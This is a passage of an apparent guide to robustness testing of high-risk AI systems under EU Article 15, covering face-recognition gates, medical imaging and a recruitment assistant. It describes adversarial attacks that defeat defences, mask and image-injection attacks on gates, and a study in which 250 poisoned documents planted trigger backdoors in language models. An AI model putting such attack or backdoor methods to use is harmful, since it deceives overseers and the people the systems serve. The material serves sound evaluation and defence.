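The gate accepts 98.2% of travellers overall, a drop of less than one percentage point. For people with glasses in low sun, it accepts 75%, a drop of 24 points. Splitting the results by one condition at a time would not reveal this, because the error rate is 2.9% for everyone with glasses and 8.5% for everyone in low sun.

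Worst-group performance depends on which groups the tester chooses. A provider that reports results only by age and sex will miss a problem that affects people who wear glasses. A reviewer who splits the data into hundreds of small groups will find some bad results by chance. It helps to define the groups in the test plan and to check unexpected results with a second test.

The reviewer should report each group's error rate along with the ratio between them, because the ratio doesn't show how high the rates are. If one gate wrongly rejects 0.1% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 10. A second gate that wrongly rejects 2% and 4% of those groups has a ratio of only 2, but it is worse for both.

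### Face recognition at NIST

The US standards agency NIST runs ongoing independent tests of face recognition software. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the companies do not have. Grother (2026), one of the scientists responsible for the tests, stresses in the talk *Face Recognition* that they are not a certification.

Two error rates matter when software compares two photographs. Both depend on a threshold, the similarity score above which the software declares a match:

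false non-match rate = share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold

false match rate = share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold

NIST tests searches by looking up people whose photograph is in the database. It counts how often the search fails to return the right photograph with a score at or above the threshold.

Face recognition software has improved greatly. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. In another demonstration, current algorithms found an old portrait of Grother among 12 million people, even when he searched with a picture of himself in full profile. A gate can still run an old version, so a buyer should check that the algorithm in the NIST results is the one in the product.

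According to Grother, the remaining errors come from very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading algorithms are converging on the established benchmarks and competition is moving to demographic differences and difficult images. These conditions matter most for a border gate.

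Ageing is a good example. NIST searched a database of 1.6 million people with photographs taken 10 to 15 years after the stored ones. One algorithm from 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60. Some other algorithms did much better on teenagers. An airport whose gates accept long-lived passports could ask for results on travellers who were teenagers in their passport photograph.

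The demographic results show how much a single threshold can hide. Grother gives the false match rates of one algorithm for pairs of different men aged 20 to 35. The threshold was the same for all of them, and its nominal false match rate was 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000:

| Both men born in | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
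| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghanaian men is about 15 times the rate for Polish men. A gate that only compares a traveller with a passport gives an impostor one attempt per passport, so either rate may be tolerable. A database search makes many comparisons. If it compares a face separately with N others, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

If the database held 1,000 men of his own age group and origin, an innocent Polish man would have a 4% chance of a false match and an innocent Ghanaian man a 48% chance. A police force would use a stricter threshold for searches, but the difference between groups could remain. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms do not make separate comparisons. The formula does not apply to them, so only a search test will give their error rates.

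The two kinds of error also have different causes, which affects what a reviewer should test. False matches between similar faces occur even with perfect photographs, for example because the training data contained too few people from one region, and a better camera will not prevent them. False non-matches depend heavily on the image. Poor light can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. The airport can correct the lighting and camera height, so a reviewer who finds more rejections in one group should measure these before attributing them to the algorithm.

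In 2019, NIST found demographic differences in most of the algorithms it tested. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes these differences as persistent in the September 2026 results.

NIST tests algorithms on stored photographs, so its results cannot show how a particular camera behaves in front of a particular window. But a reviewer can use those results to skip some basic accuracy tests and spend the time examining the installed system.

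### Held-out hospitals and patient groups

Medical imaging has no programme like NIST's, and the main method there is to test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The reviewer first gets a list of every site whose images the developers used to train or tune the model. The reviewer then chooses other hospitals, fixes one definition of the disease, runs the unchanged software on their images and compares the results with those from the original sites. Setting aside some patients from the original hospitals is not enough, because their images come from the same scanners, staff and working habits as the training data.

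In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. A model trained on data from two of them had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two, but 0.815 at the third. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the images from one training hospital and 1% of those from the other, and networks could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly. Ranking the two hospitals' combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The model's AUC of 0.931 therefore partly reflected how well it recognised hospitals.

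Differences in performance between patient groups can also change at held-out sites. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) adjusted models so that error rates were similar across patient groups at the original site, but the rates were often no longer similar at new hospitals. A reviewer should therefore recalculate worst-group performance at each site and not rely on a fairness result from the provider's data.

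A more recent study of AI in live use, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Radiologists read 260,739 of the examinations with AI support. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

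This is good news about robustness, since the benefit appeared in ordinary practice, not only on a curated set of images. But the radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the groups read with and without it. The figures also measure radiologists and software together, so an attentive radiologist may have made up for a model that was weak on some images. The main results pool all 12 sites, so a hospital with an unusual scanner would still want results for that scanner.

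Held-out tests are the most realistic of the methods here, but they rarely show why performance fell. A hospital used for testing, for example, may have new patients, machines and doctors all at once. The reviewer has to change one thing at a time to separate the causes.

### Graded corruption

In a corruption test, the reviewer takes inputs with known answers and damages them in measured steps. For the gate, they could darken 2,000 face images at five levels of severity and record the share of genuine travellers that the matcher rejects at each level:

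| Darkening | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3% | 12% | 40% |

The average over the five levels is 11.5%, which is of little use to the airport. It needs to know that rejections rise steeply after level 3 and how often the light at its gate is that bad. A light meter placed beside the gate for a few weeks would show how often this happens.

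The reviewer should track false matches as well as false non-matches, in which the system rejects a genuine traveller, because poorer images can make a matcher more likely to accept impostors. Grother shows that at very low resolution, 32 by 24 pixels in one example, photographs of different people can receive high similarity scores. Both kinds of error increase as faces turn further from the camera.

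Simulated damage is easy to produce and repeat, but it omits some effects of real conditions. Darkening an image file, for example, does not reproduce the glare, sensor noise or squinting in a picture taken against the sun. NIST has met this problem in its tests of software that measures image quality. The 2025 edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) added images blurred by real air turbulence to the artificially blurred ones. The team had also discovered in 2024 that the recorded head angles in one test set were wrong by 10 degrees. Reviewers should check some of their own reference answers, because an error in them looks like a fault in the system.

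Hendrycks and Dietterich popularized this kind of test in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applied 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to a standard collection of photographs at five levels of severity. WILDS, published in 2021, instead used real shifts in data, including tissue images from different hospitals. A standard model's accuracy on those images fell from 93% at the hospitals it was trained on to 70% at a new one.

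ImageNet-C and WILDS are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 image models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial corruption was a poor guide to robustness to natural shifts. Models with broader training later scored above 90% on the new hospital in WILDS. In 2025, LAION-C pointed out that web images already include plenty of blur and compression, so ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on them on anything unfamiliar. It introduced six new distortions, on which the best models matched or beat the best human observers. If a provider cites a high ImageNet-C score as proof of robustness, the reviewer should ask how the system performs on images from the deployer's own cameras.

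### Missing and wrong data fields

Recruitment, credit and many hospital systems work on records instead of images. To test them, the reviewer takes a set of real records and changes one field at a time by deleting it, replacing it with an old value, or making a typical mistake, such as entering a weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms. The reviewer then counts how many decisions change and checks whether the system warned anyone.

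Some changes to an input should not affect a system's decision. If a reviewer saves 500 CVs in a second file format and 30 candidates move between the shortlist and the rejected pile, 6% of decisions depended on the format. This test is easy to run because the reviewer does not need to know which candidates deserved the job, but a system that makes the same mistakes in both formats can still pass.

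To test how a system handles missing data, a reviewer should copy the patterns in which data are really missing, for example by removing all laboratory results for the two hours when the laboratory system was down last month. Deleting fields at random does not reproduce these patterns. In a hospital, a blood test is usually missing because nobody thought the patient needed it, so its absence carries information. The sepsis model in Michigan may have learned from such signs of what doctors suspected.

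### Fault injection

Fault injection means breaking parts of the system deliberately to see how the rest reacts. It needs a test copy, since nobody should do this to a gate in use. The procedure is as follows:

1. List the components and the ways in which each can fail: the camera freezes, the network slows down, the disk fills up, the clock is wrong.
2. Write down the safe response to each fault and how quickly it must come.
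3. Cause one fault, record what the system does, and measure the time until it raises an alarm.
4. Repair the fault and check that the system returns to normal, with no traveller's data left over from before.
5. Repeat with pairs of faults that are likely to occur together, such as a power cut that stops a camera and the network.

The most dangerous faults produce an answer that looks normal. Suppose the connection to the police database fails and the search returns an empty list. If the gate's software treats an empty list as "not wanted", everybody passes and no one notices. A frozen camera is nearly as bad. The gate keeps using the previous traveller's image, so it rejects the next traveller and sends them to an officer. The officer compares face and passport, finds no problem and lets them through, although the database search used the previous traveller's face.

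Backups need the same testing. A second camera is little help if it faces the same window or shares a power supply with the first. The reviewer should switch off the main component while the system is busy, because a backup that works when the arrivals hall is quiet may fail when it is full.

A simple summary of a fault-injection test is the share of injected faults that the system detects. If it detects 36 out of 40, the rate is 90%, but the four it missed deserve more attention than the percentage. The test covers only faults that someone thought to list, and records of past breakdowns at similar sites are a good source of faults to add.

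### Recognising the limits of the system

No system works in all conditions, so the reviewer must also test whether it notices when it is out of its depth. Many systems attach a confidence to each answer. The confidence is well calibrated if, of all the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. To measure this, the reviewer sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with its accuracy:

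calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × difference between average confidence and accuracy)

Suppose an X-ray program gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 94% of them right, then gives 200 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 70% of them right. The calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 percentage points, and 4 of those points come from the second group. If those 200 images are from a new scanner, the program is overconfident where its users need a warning. Good calibration on the provider's data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on shifted data, and the reviewer should measure it again there.

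Face matchers usually give a similarity score, which is not a probability. One algorithm gave the Lennon pictures a score of 6803.72 and another gave them 0.4118, and both scores meant a strong match. The equivalent question is whether the threshold achieves the promised false match rate for the people and images at this airport. The figures for Polish and Ghanaian men suggest that it may do so for one group but not another.

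When its confidence is low, a system can abstain, which means passing the case to a person. Its performance then has two measures, the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases. Suppose a gate that decides every case makes 40 errors on 1,000 travellers in low sun. If it refers the 100 least certain cases to an officer and makes 9 errors on the other 900, its error rate falls from 4% to 1%. The reviewer should check that the referred cases included most of the original errors, and find out who those 100 travellers were. If the gate reaches 1% by referring every traveller with dark skin, it still does not work for them, and they have to wait for an officer.

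Many face-recognition systems use a separate image-quality score to decide when to abstain. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reports that software is only gradually getting better at predicting when a match will fail. Better matchers have made this harder in one respect, because they succeed with images that look poor. According to Singal's *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (2026), low scores did not always predict failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. A system with a strict quality threshold may therefore turn away people it could have recognised. Yang and colleagues add that such a threshold could reject some demographic groups more often than others.

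The quality check should stay, given the false matches at very low resolution. To test it, the reviewer should run the matcher on the images that the check rejects as well as those it accepts. If the matcher does equally well on both, the check is too strict or measures the wrong thing. The reviewer should also give the system inputs that have no right answer, such as an empty scene, two faces or a picture of a suitcase, and confirm that it rejects them.

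### Safe shutdown and human takeover

The safe state after a failure depends on the system. A border gate should normally stay shut when it fails, but it must open in a fire. A sepsis alarm cannot safely fail in silence, because its screen is also empty when no patient is at risk. Staff need a clear sign that the alarm is off, and the hospital needs a procedure to follow until it works again. The reviewer can test both by switching off the alarm on a test ward and asking the nurses an hour later whether any patient has been flagged.

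Plans often name a human as the backup. That works only if the person can act before harm occurs:

time to detect the problem + time to respond + time to act < time until harm

Suppose the gate sounds an alarm two seconds after a doubtful match, and the officer in charge of six gates takes 15 seconds to look up and walk over. If the door has already opened, the traveller will be gone, so the arrangement is safe only if the door stays shut until the officer decides. With an industrial robot, a person may have no time to intervene. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in half a second, so the robot's arm has to stop by itself.

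Reviewers should measure these times in unannounced drills, including at the end of a night shift, and look at the slowest responses as well as the average. They should also test whether staff can keep up when gates fail. If six gates that each handle four travellers a minute fail together, 24 people a minute need an officer. A single officer who checks two a minute falls behind by 22 every minute and will soon feel pressure to let travellers through without a proper check.

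The officer who takes over from the gate may also be less accurate than its face-matching software. Grother notes that software is far better than humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, particularly when the humans are tired, untrained or under time pressure, as at a border. Officers have some advantages because they can ask questions and look at the document, but the gate sends them the hard cases, and they work in the same bad light. A fair test would give officers similar cases in the same light, mix volunteers carrying other people's passports in with the honest travellers, and count how many of those volunteers get through.

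## Testing against deliberate attack

Low sun affects whoever happens to be at the gate, but an attacker looks for a weakness and returns to it. A gate that fails once in 10,000 ordinary crossings may fail every time for someone who has found the right mask, so the average error rate is a poor measure of this risk. The reviewer must first decide which attackers to consider, then search for the worst input each could produce.

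### The threat model

A threat model describes the attackers a system should withstand: what they want, what they know and what they can change. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by these three features and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. Attackers may want to stop a system from working, make it give wrong answers or extract private information, according to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*.

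For the border gate, a reviewer might write down five attackers:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller with somebody else's passport | Enter under a false name | Has used gates of this make | Their own face, for one or two attempts |
| Wanted person with a genuine passport | Avoid a match in the police database | Has used gates of this make | Their own appearance |
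| Bribed technician | Let others through | Wiring and software version | The image on its way from camera to matcher |
| Worker at a firm that labels photographs | Plant a weakness for later use | Part of the training data | A few hundred photographs or labels |
| Buyer of a discarded gate | Copy the model or recover faces | Everything stored in the gate | Any input, as often as they like |

The first two attackers have opposite aims, so the reviewer has to test both. A stricter threshold stops more impostors at the passport check but lets more wanted people through the database search.

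The number of attempts matters too. If a disguise works 5% of the time, a traveller with two attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through. Someone who owns a discarded gate can practise at home until they find a disguise that works nearly every time, and then needs only one attempt at the airport. If a provider assumes in its threat model that attackers never get hold of the equipment, the reviewer should ask what happens to old gates.

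Each kind of attack in Article 15(5) needs its own test:

| Attack | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Search for the worst altered input within agreed limits; for cameras, also try masks and replayed video | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Data poisoning | Trace where the data came from; plant harmless marked records in a copy of the data pipeline | Share of planted records that the provider catches |
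| Poisoned pre-trained components | Compare the file and its behaviour with a trusted copy | Unexplained differences |
| Confidentiality attacks | Try to tell who is in the training data, reconstruct faces or copy the model | Success beyond chance |

Article 15(5), as worded on the European Commission's page, covers measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them. After a mask fools the gate, the reviewer should therefore check whether the gate logged anything unusual and whether anyone looked at the log. Hostile instructions to language models are also a form of evasion, but they need different tests.

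### The worst input within a limit

In an adversarial test, the tester starts from a real input and looks for the small change that does the most damage:

worst-case loss = maximum of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the real input, y is the right answer and f is the model. The loss ℓ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, must not exceed the limit ε. Researchers often define the size as the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values are stored as numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each one by at most 8, which a person would hardly notice. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still gets right under attack.

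Nobody can try every permitted change. The face image of 37,632 values has 17 options for each value, from 8 below to 8 above. Testers follow the gradient instead: they take a small step that raises the loss, pull the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeat. In their study of defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 steps. This finds a bad input, but perhaps not the worst one, so the measured result can only be too favourable:

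true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Suppose a matcher is right on 960 of 1,000 unaltered photographs. One attack succeeds on 310 of those, which leaves a robust accuracy of 65%. A second attack succeeds on 40 of the remaining 650, which lowers the figure to 61%. A third succeeds on none of the rest. The reviewer can conclude that robust accuracy on these photographs is at most 61%, but a fourth attack might lower it further. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single working attack is enough to break a defence.

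If testers find no successful attack, that is stronger evidence of robustness after three weeks of work by specialists than after an afternoon with a public tool. The review report should therefore list the attacks tried, the access the testers had and the time they spent, including on attacks that failed.

### Why tests must adapt to the defence

Some defences stop the attack without removing the weakness. For example, a provider might add a step that rounds every brightness value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the matcher. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search gets stuck at the start. Images that fool the matcher still exist, and an attacker can find them by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients.

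Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. In an earlier study, researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. The original testers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without fitting it to their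 own. The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the failed ones, but they relied on a careful study of how each defence worked, which the original tests had lacked.

The defenders in these cases were mostly academics who published their code and, in all but one case, accepted the new results. When a commercial provider reports that its attacks on its own system failed, a reviewer should be at least as suspicious as of these academics' claims.

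A reviewer who has only the provider's report can still look for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe:

- A crude attack with a single step does better than one with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access.
- Random changes find failures that the gradient search missed.
- A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.
- With no limit on the change at all, some attacks still fail. An attacker who may replace the whole picture should always win.

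Each of these results shows that the attack was weak, and the provider's figure for robust accuracy is then worth very little.

AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that this was impossible. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of attacks on published defences, the best combination of 2025 agents broke 37% of defences taken from real research code and 87% of simplified ones written like homework exercises. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the share is probably higher now. A reviewer can use them to try many ideas with little effort, and should assume that attackers do the same. But an agent's failure to break a defence, like a human's, does not prove that the defence is sound.

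A newer method prepares the test before training. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) proposes "canaries", worst-case examples that auditors use as probes, and found systematic weaknesses that standard evaluations had missed. Because the canaries are inserted during training, a reviewer who arrives after training can use this method only if the provider retrains the model.

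### Results on standard benchmarks

Since 2020, researchers have compared defended image classifiers on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that produced lower robustness figures than originally published for almost all the defences it was tried on. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because developers can tune defences to a fixed set. Undefended models usually score close to zero.

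Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 defended models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. These are the most robust models for three collections of images:

| Images | Limit ε | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
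| ImageNet, a thousand classes | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Defences have improved since 2018, when the best one that Athalye and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 kept 47% accuracy under a nearly identical limit. That defence was adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Most models on the leaderboard are still based on it. But the newest model there dates from 2024, and a change that people barely notice still defeats the best one on a quarter of small pictures of things like cats and lorries.

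The last two columns show that defended models make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. The most robust ImageNet model gets 21% of them wrong, while the best ordinary model gets 9% wrong. Part of this gap comes from the two models' different designs. When Bunzel matched each defended ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Since Article 15 requires accuracy as well as resistance to attack, a reviewer should measure both on the same version of the system. Otherwise, a provider could report the accuracy of its ordinary model and the robustness of its defended one.

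None of these figures applies directly to a face matcher or an X-ray program. Adversarial training also works best against the kind of change it used. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may not resist a large change to a few of them, such as a pattern on a pair of glasses. Reviewers should use the threat model to choose which changes to test, because a traveller can seldom make the changes in the benchmark.

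### What a guarantee covers

A mathematical guarantee proves that no change within a certain distance can alter the answer, even one made by an attack not yet invented. Exact verification treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities and, for a given image and distance, either proves that no harmful change exists or finds one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods did not work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods can handle larger networks because they may leave some images uncertified. Their proofs are valid, but an image they fail to certify may still be safe. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that most formal methods are still limited to models much smaller than those in practical use.

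One way round this limit is to design the network so that its robustness can be proved. If a change of size d to the input can move the model's score by at most K × d, and the score is m away from the point where the answer flips, no change smaller than m/K can flip it. For ordinary networks, the provable value of K is so large that m/K is too small to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks from parts that keep K at 1 and scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. Size alone therefore no longer rules out this approach, but the developer has to choose such a design at the start, because a reviewer cannot add the guarantee to a finished ordinary model.

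Randomised smoothing works with almost any model:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.
2. Run the model on all the copies and take the most common answer as the result.
3. From the counts, calculate pA, a cautious low estimate of how often the model gives the most common answer, and pB, a cautious high estimate for the runner-up.
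4. Calculate the radius within which the result cannot change:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

Unlike the ε above, this radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 is about 163. An attacker who stays within it could change one value by 163, or a hundred values by 16 each. If they change all 37,632 values in the face image equally, each can change by only 0.84, less than a single step, so the certificate, though sound, covers very little.

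More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer for 49% of images within a radius of 0.5, but only 12% within a radius of 3. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised the 49% figure to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with a second model. Certification is also slow because it commonly takes tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per image. Processing 100,000 copies one after another, at a millisecond each, would keep a traveller waiting for 100 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of almost ten times, which would still leave a wait of about ten seconds. Parallel processing would shorten the wait further.

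Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people read more into such certificates than they prove. A certificate shows that the model's answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. A model that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also have one. Rotating or shifting an image usually takes it outside the radius. Certificates also don't usually cover hidden weaknesses from poisoned data or theft of the model. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so the provider should keep them confidential.

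If a provider offers a certified radius as evidence, the reviewer should ask which attackers in the threat model are limited to changes within that radius. At the border gate there may be none, since a mask changes far more of the image. The reviewer should also check that the gate runs the smoothed version, because a provider may be tempted to certify that version and install the faster original, which the certificate does not cover.

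### Masks, replayed video and injected images

Impostors at a gate rarely edit pixels. They hold up a photograph, play a video on a tablet or wear a mask, all of which biometric specialists call presentation attacks. Many systems have a separate detector for them, which looks for signs such as the glare of a screen or the absence of small movements. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test such detectors and defines two error rates:

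APCER = share of attacks of one kind that the detector accepts as genuine

BPCER = share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks

The abbreviations stand for attack presentation and bona fide presentation classification error rate. The tester calculates the first separately for each kind of attack, for a reason that an invented result makes clear:

| Attack | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
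|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Paper mask | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Video on a tablet | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Silicone mask | 150 | 30 | 20% |

Impostors can choose their method, so the relevant figure is 20% rather than the 6.5% average. The 0% result, based on 150 independent attempts, is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. If the tester used the same three photographs fifty times each, the attempts were not independent, and the result is weaker evidence of a low rate.

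A stricter detector misses fewer attacks but flags more honest travellers. If a stricter setting cut the rate for silicone masks from 20% to 5% but raised the BPCER from 1% to 8%, 800 of every 10,000 honest travellers would have to see an officer, instead of 100. A provider therefore needs to report both rates. The reviewer should also calculate the BPCER for different groups and conditions, because low sun, heavy make-up or a scar could cause the detector to flag an honest traveller.

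To get through the gate, a mask must get past the detector and also resemble the person in the passport. If the detector misses 20% of silicone masks and the matcher accepts 60% of those, the gate lets 12% through. The 12% describes the actual risk, but the reviewer needs the other two figures to know which part to improve. The reviewer needs another test for the wanted person in the threat model. In this test, volunteers whose photographs are in a test database use make-up, glasses or a partial mask to try to avoid a match.

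In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false image directly into the software, bypassing the camera, so there is no screen glare or mask edge to detect. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the camera, so a good result under it is not evidence that a system resists injection. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from 2024, covers injection. The risk is greatest when people prove their identity on their own phones, because the attacker controls the device. A gate is harder to reach, but a bribed technician can open it. The reviewer can connect a substitute camera to a test gate and check whether the software detects that the images come from an unknown source, stops, and raises an alarm.

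### Poisoned data and components

Poisoning happens before the review begins and can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger, such as the pair of glasses linked to one passport. Ordinary tests therefore seldom reveal it.

Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

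The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. When the team poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models so that they would comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

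The main experiment used a harmless behaviour and models smaller than the leading ones. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The number 250 applies to these language models, and backdooring a face matcher might take more or fewer. But the result undermines the common argument that a data set is safe because any bad material must be a tiny fraction of it.

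It also shows why spot checks are weak. If the training text for the largest models consisted of 260 million documents of about 1,000 words or word fragments each, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250. Tracing where the data came from is more promising:

- For each batch, who supplied it, when, and under what contract? A batch that nobody can explain deserves a closer look than a thousand random samples.
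- Did the provider record a digital fingerprint of each file on receipt, and does it match the file used in training? A mismatch means that somebody changed the data in between.
- Could outsiders have edited the source? Anyone can put a page on the public web, whereas photographs taken in the provider's own studio are harder to tamper with.
- Who could add, delete or relabel records, and do the logs show what they did?
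- Are there clusters of nearly identical records, or labels that a second person disagrees with?

The reviewer can test these controls as well as read about them. They could plant 60 marked records, such as photographs labelled with the wrong name, in a copy of the data pipeline and count how many the provider's checks catch. If 50 get through, the provider would probably have missed a real attacker too.

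Pre-trained components raise the same problem because the developer may never have seen their training data. The reviewer should confirm who published the component, compare its fingerprint with the publisher's, and run it beside a copy from the original source on the same inputs. These checks will not reveal a backdoor in the publisher's own version. Specialists with access to the weights can search for triggers that produce suspiciously uniform results, but finding none does not prove that the component has no backdoor. For a border gate, it may be safer to choose a component whose publisher documents its training data than to test one with no documented history.

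### Attacks on confidentiality

A model's outputs can reveal who is in its training data. Being in that data may itself be sensitive, as with a face matcher trained on police photographs or a medical model trained on patients with one disease. To test for this, the reviewer takes 500 people from the training data and 500 who are not in it, and tries to use the model's outputs to tell the two groups apart.

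Average accuracy can mislead here as well. Suppose the attack singles out 30 people as members and is right about 29 of them, but is no better than chance on the other 970. Its overall accuracy is only about 51%, yet 29 people have lost their privacy. The reviewer should therefore report how many people the attack identifies with high confidence.

A stronger attack tries to reconstruct training images, such as a recognisable face. As with adversarial examples, some of the privacy that defences appeared to provide came from weak tests. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had tested new defences with fixed attacks, and that simple changes to adapt the attack to the defence recovered substantially more. A reviewer who runs a standard reconstruction tool and gets only blurred faces should adapt the tool to the defence before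 drawing any conclusion.

The same research found that defences that made reconstruction harder tended to make the model easier to fool. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) likewise attributes privacy to features that adversarial examples can exploit. Whether a defence can avoid this trade-off is an open question. So if a provider changes its model to stop it leaking faces, the reviewer should repeat the adversarial tests on the new version, even if the old one passed.

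An attacker may also want the model itself. They can send it many inputs, train a copy on the outputs, and use the copy to develop attacks in private. The reviewer can measure how many queries it takes to build a copy that agrees with the original on, say, 95% of new faces, and how many of the attacks that work on the copy also work on the gate. Limiting the number of queries and the detail of the scores slows this copying, but it doesn't protect the model if someone buys a discarded gate that still contains it.

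## Systems built on general-purpose models

Many high-risk systems now use a model that their provider did not make. Suppose a small software company sells a recruitment assistant. An employer uploads a job description and the applicants' CVs. The assistant scores each CV from 0 to 100, briefly explains the score, and shortlists everyone who scores at least 70. The company wrote the instructions and the program that extracts text from the CVs, but the scores come from a large language model that another company runs on its own servers.

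The software company is the provider and must meet Article 15. A reviewer it hires will face some difficulties that the border gate did not pose:

- The input is open-ended. Applicants can write anything, in any language, length or layout, so nobody can list all the conditions of use.
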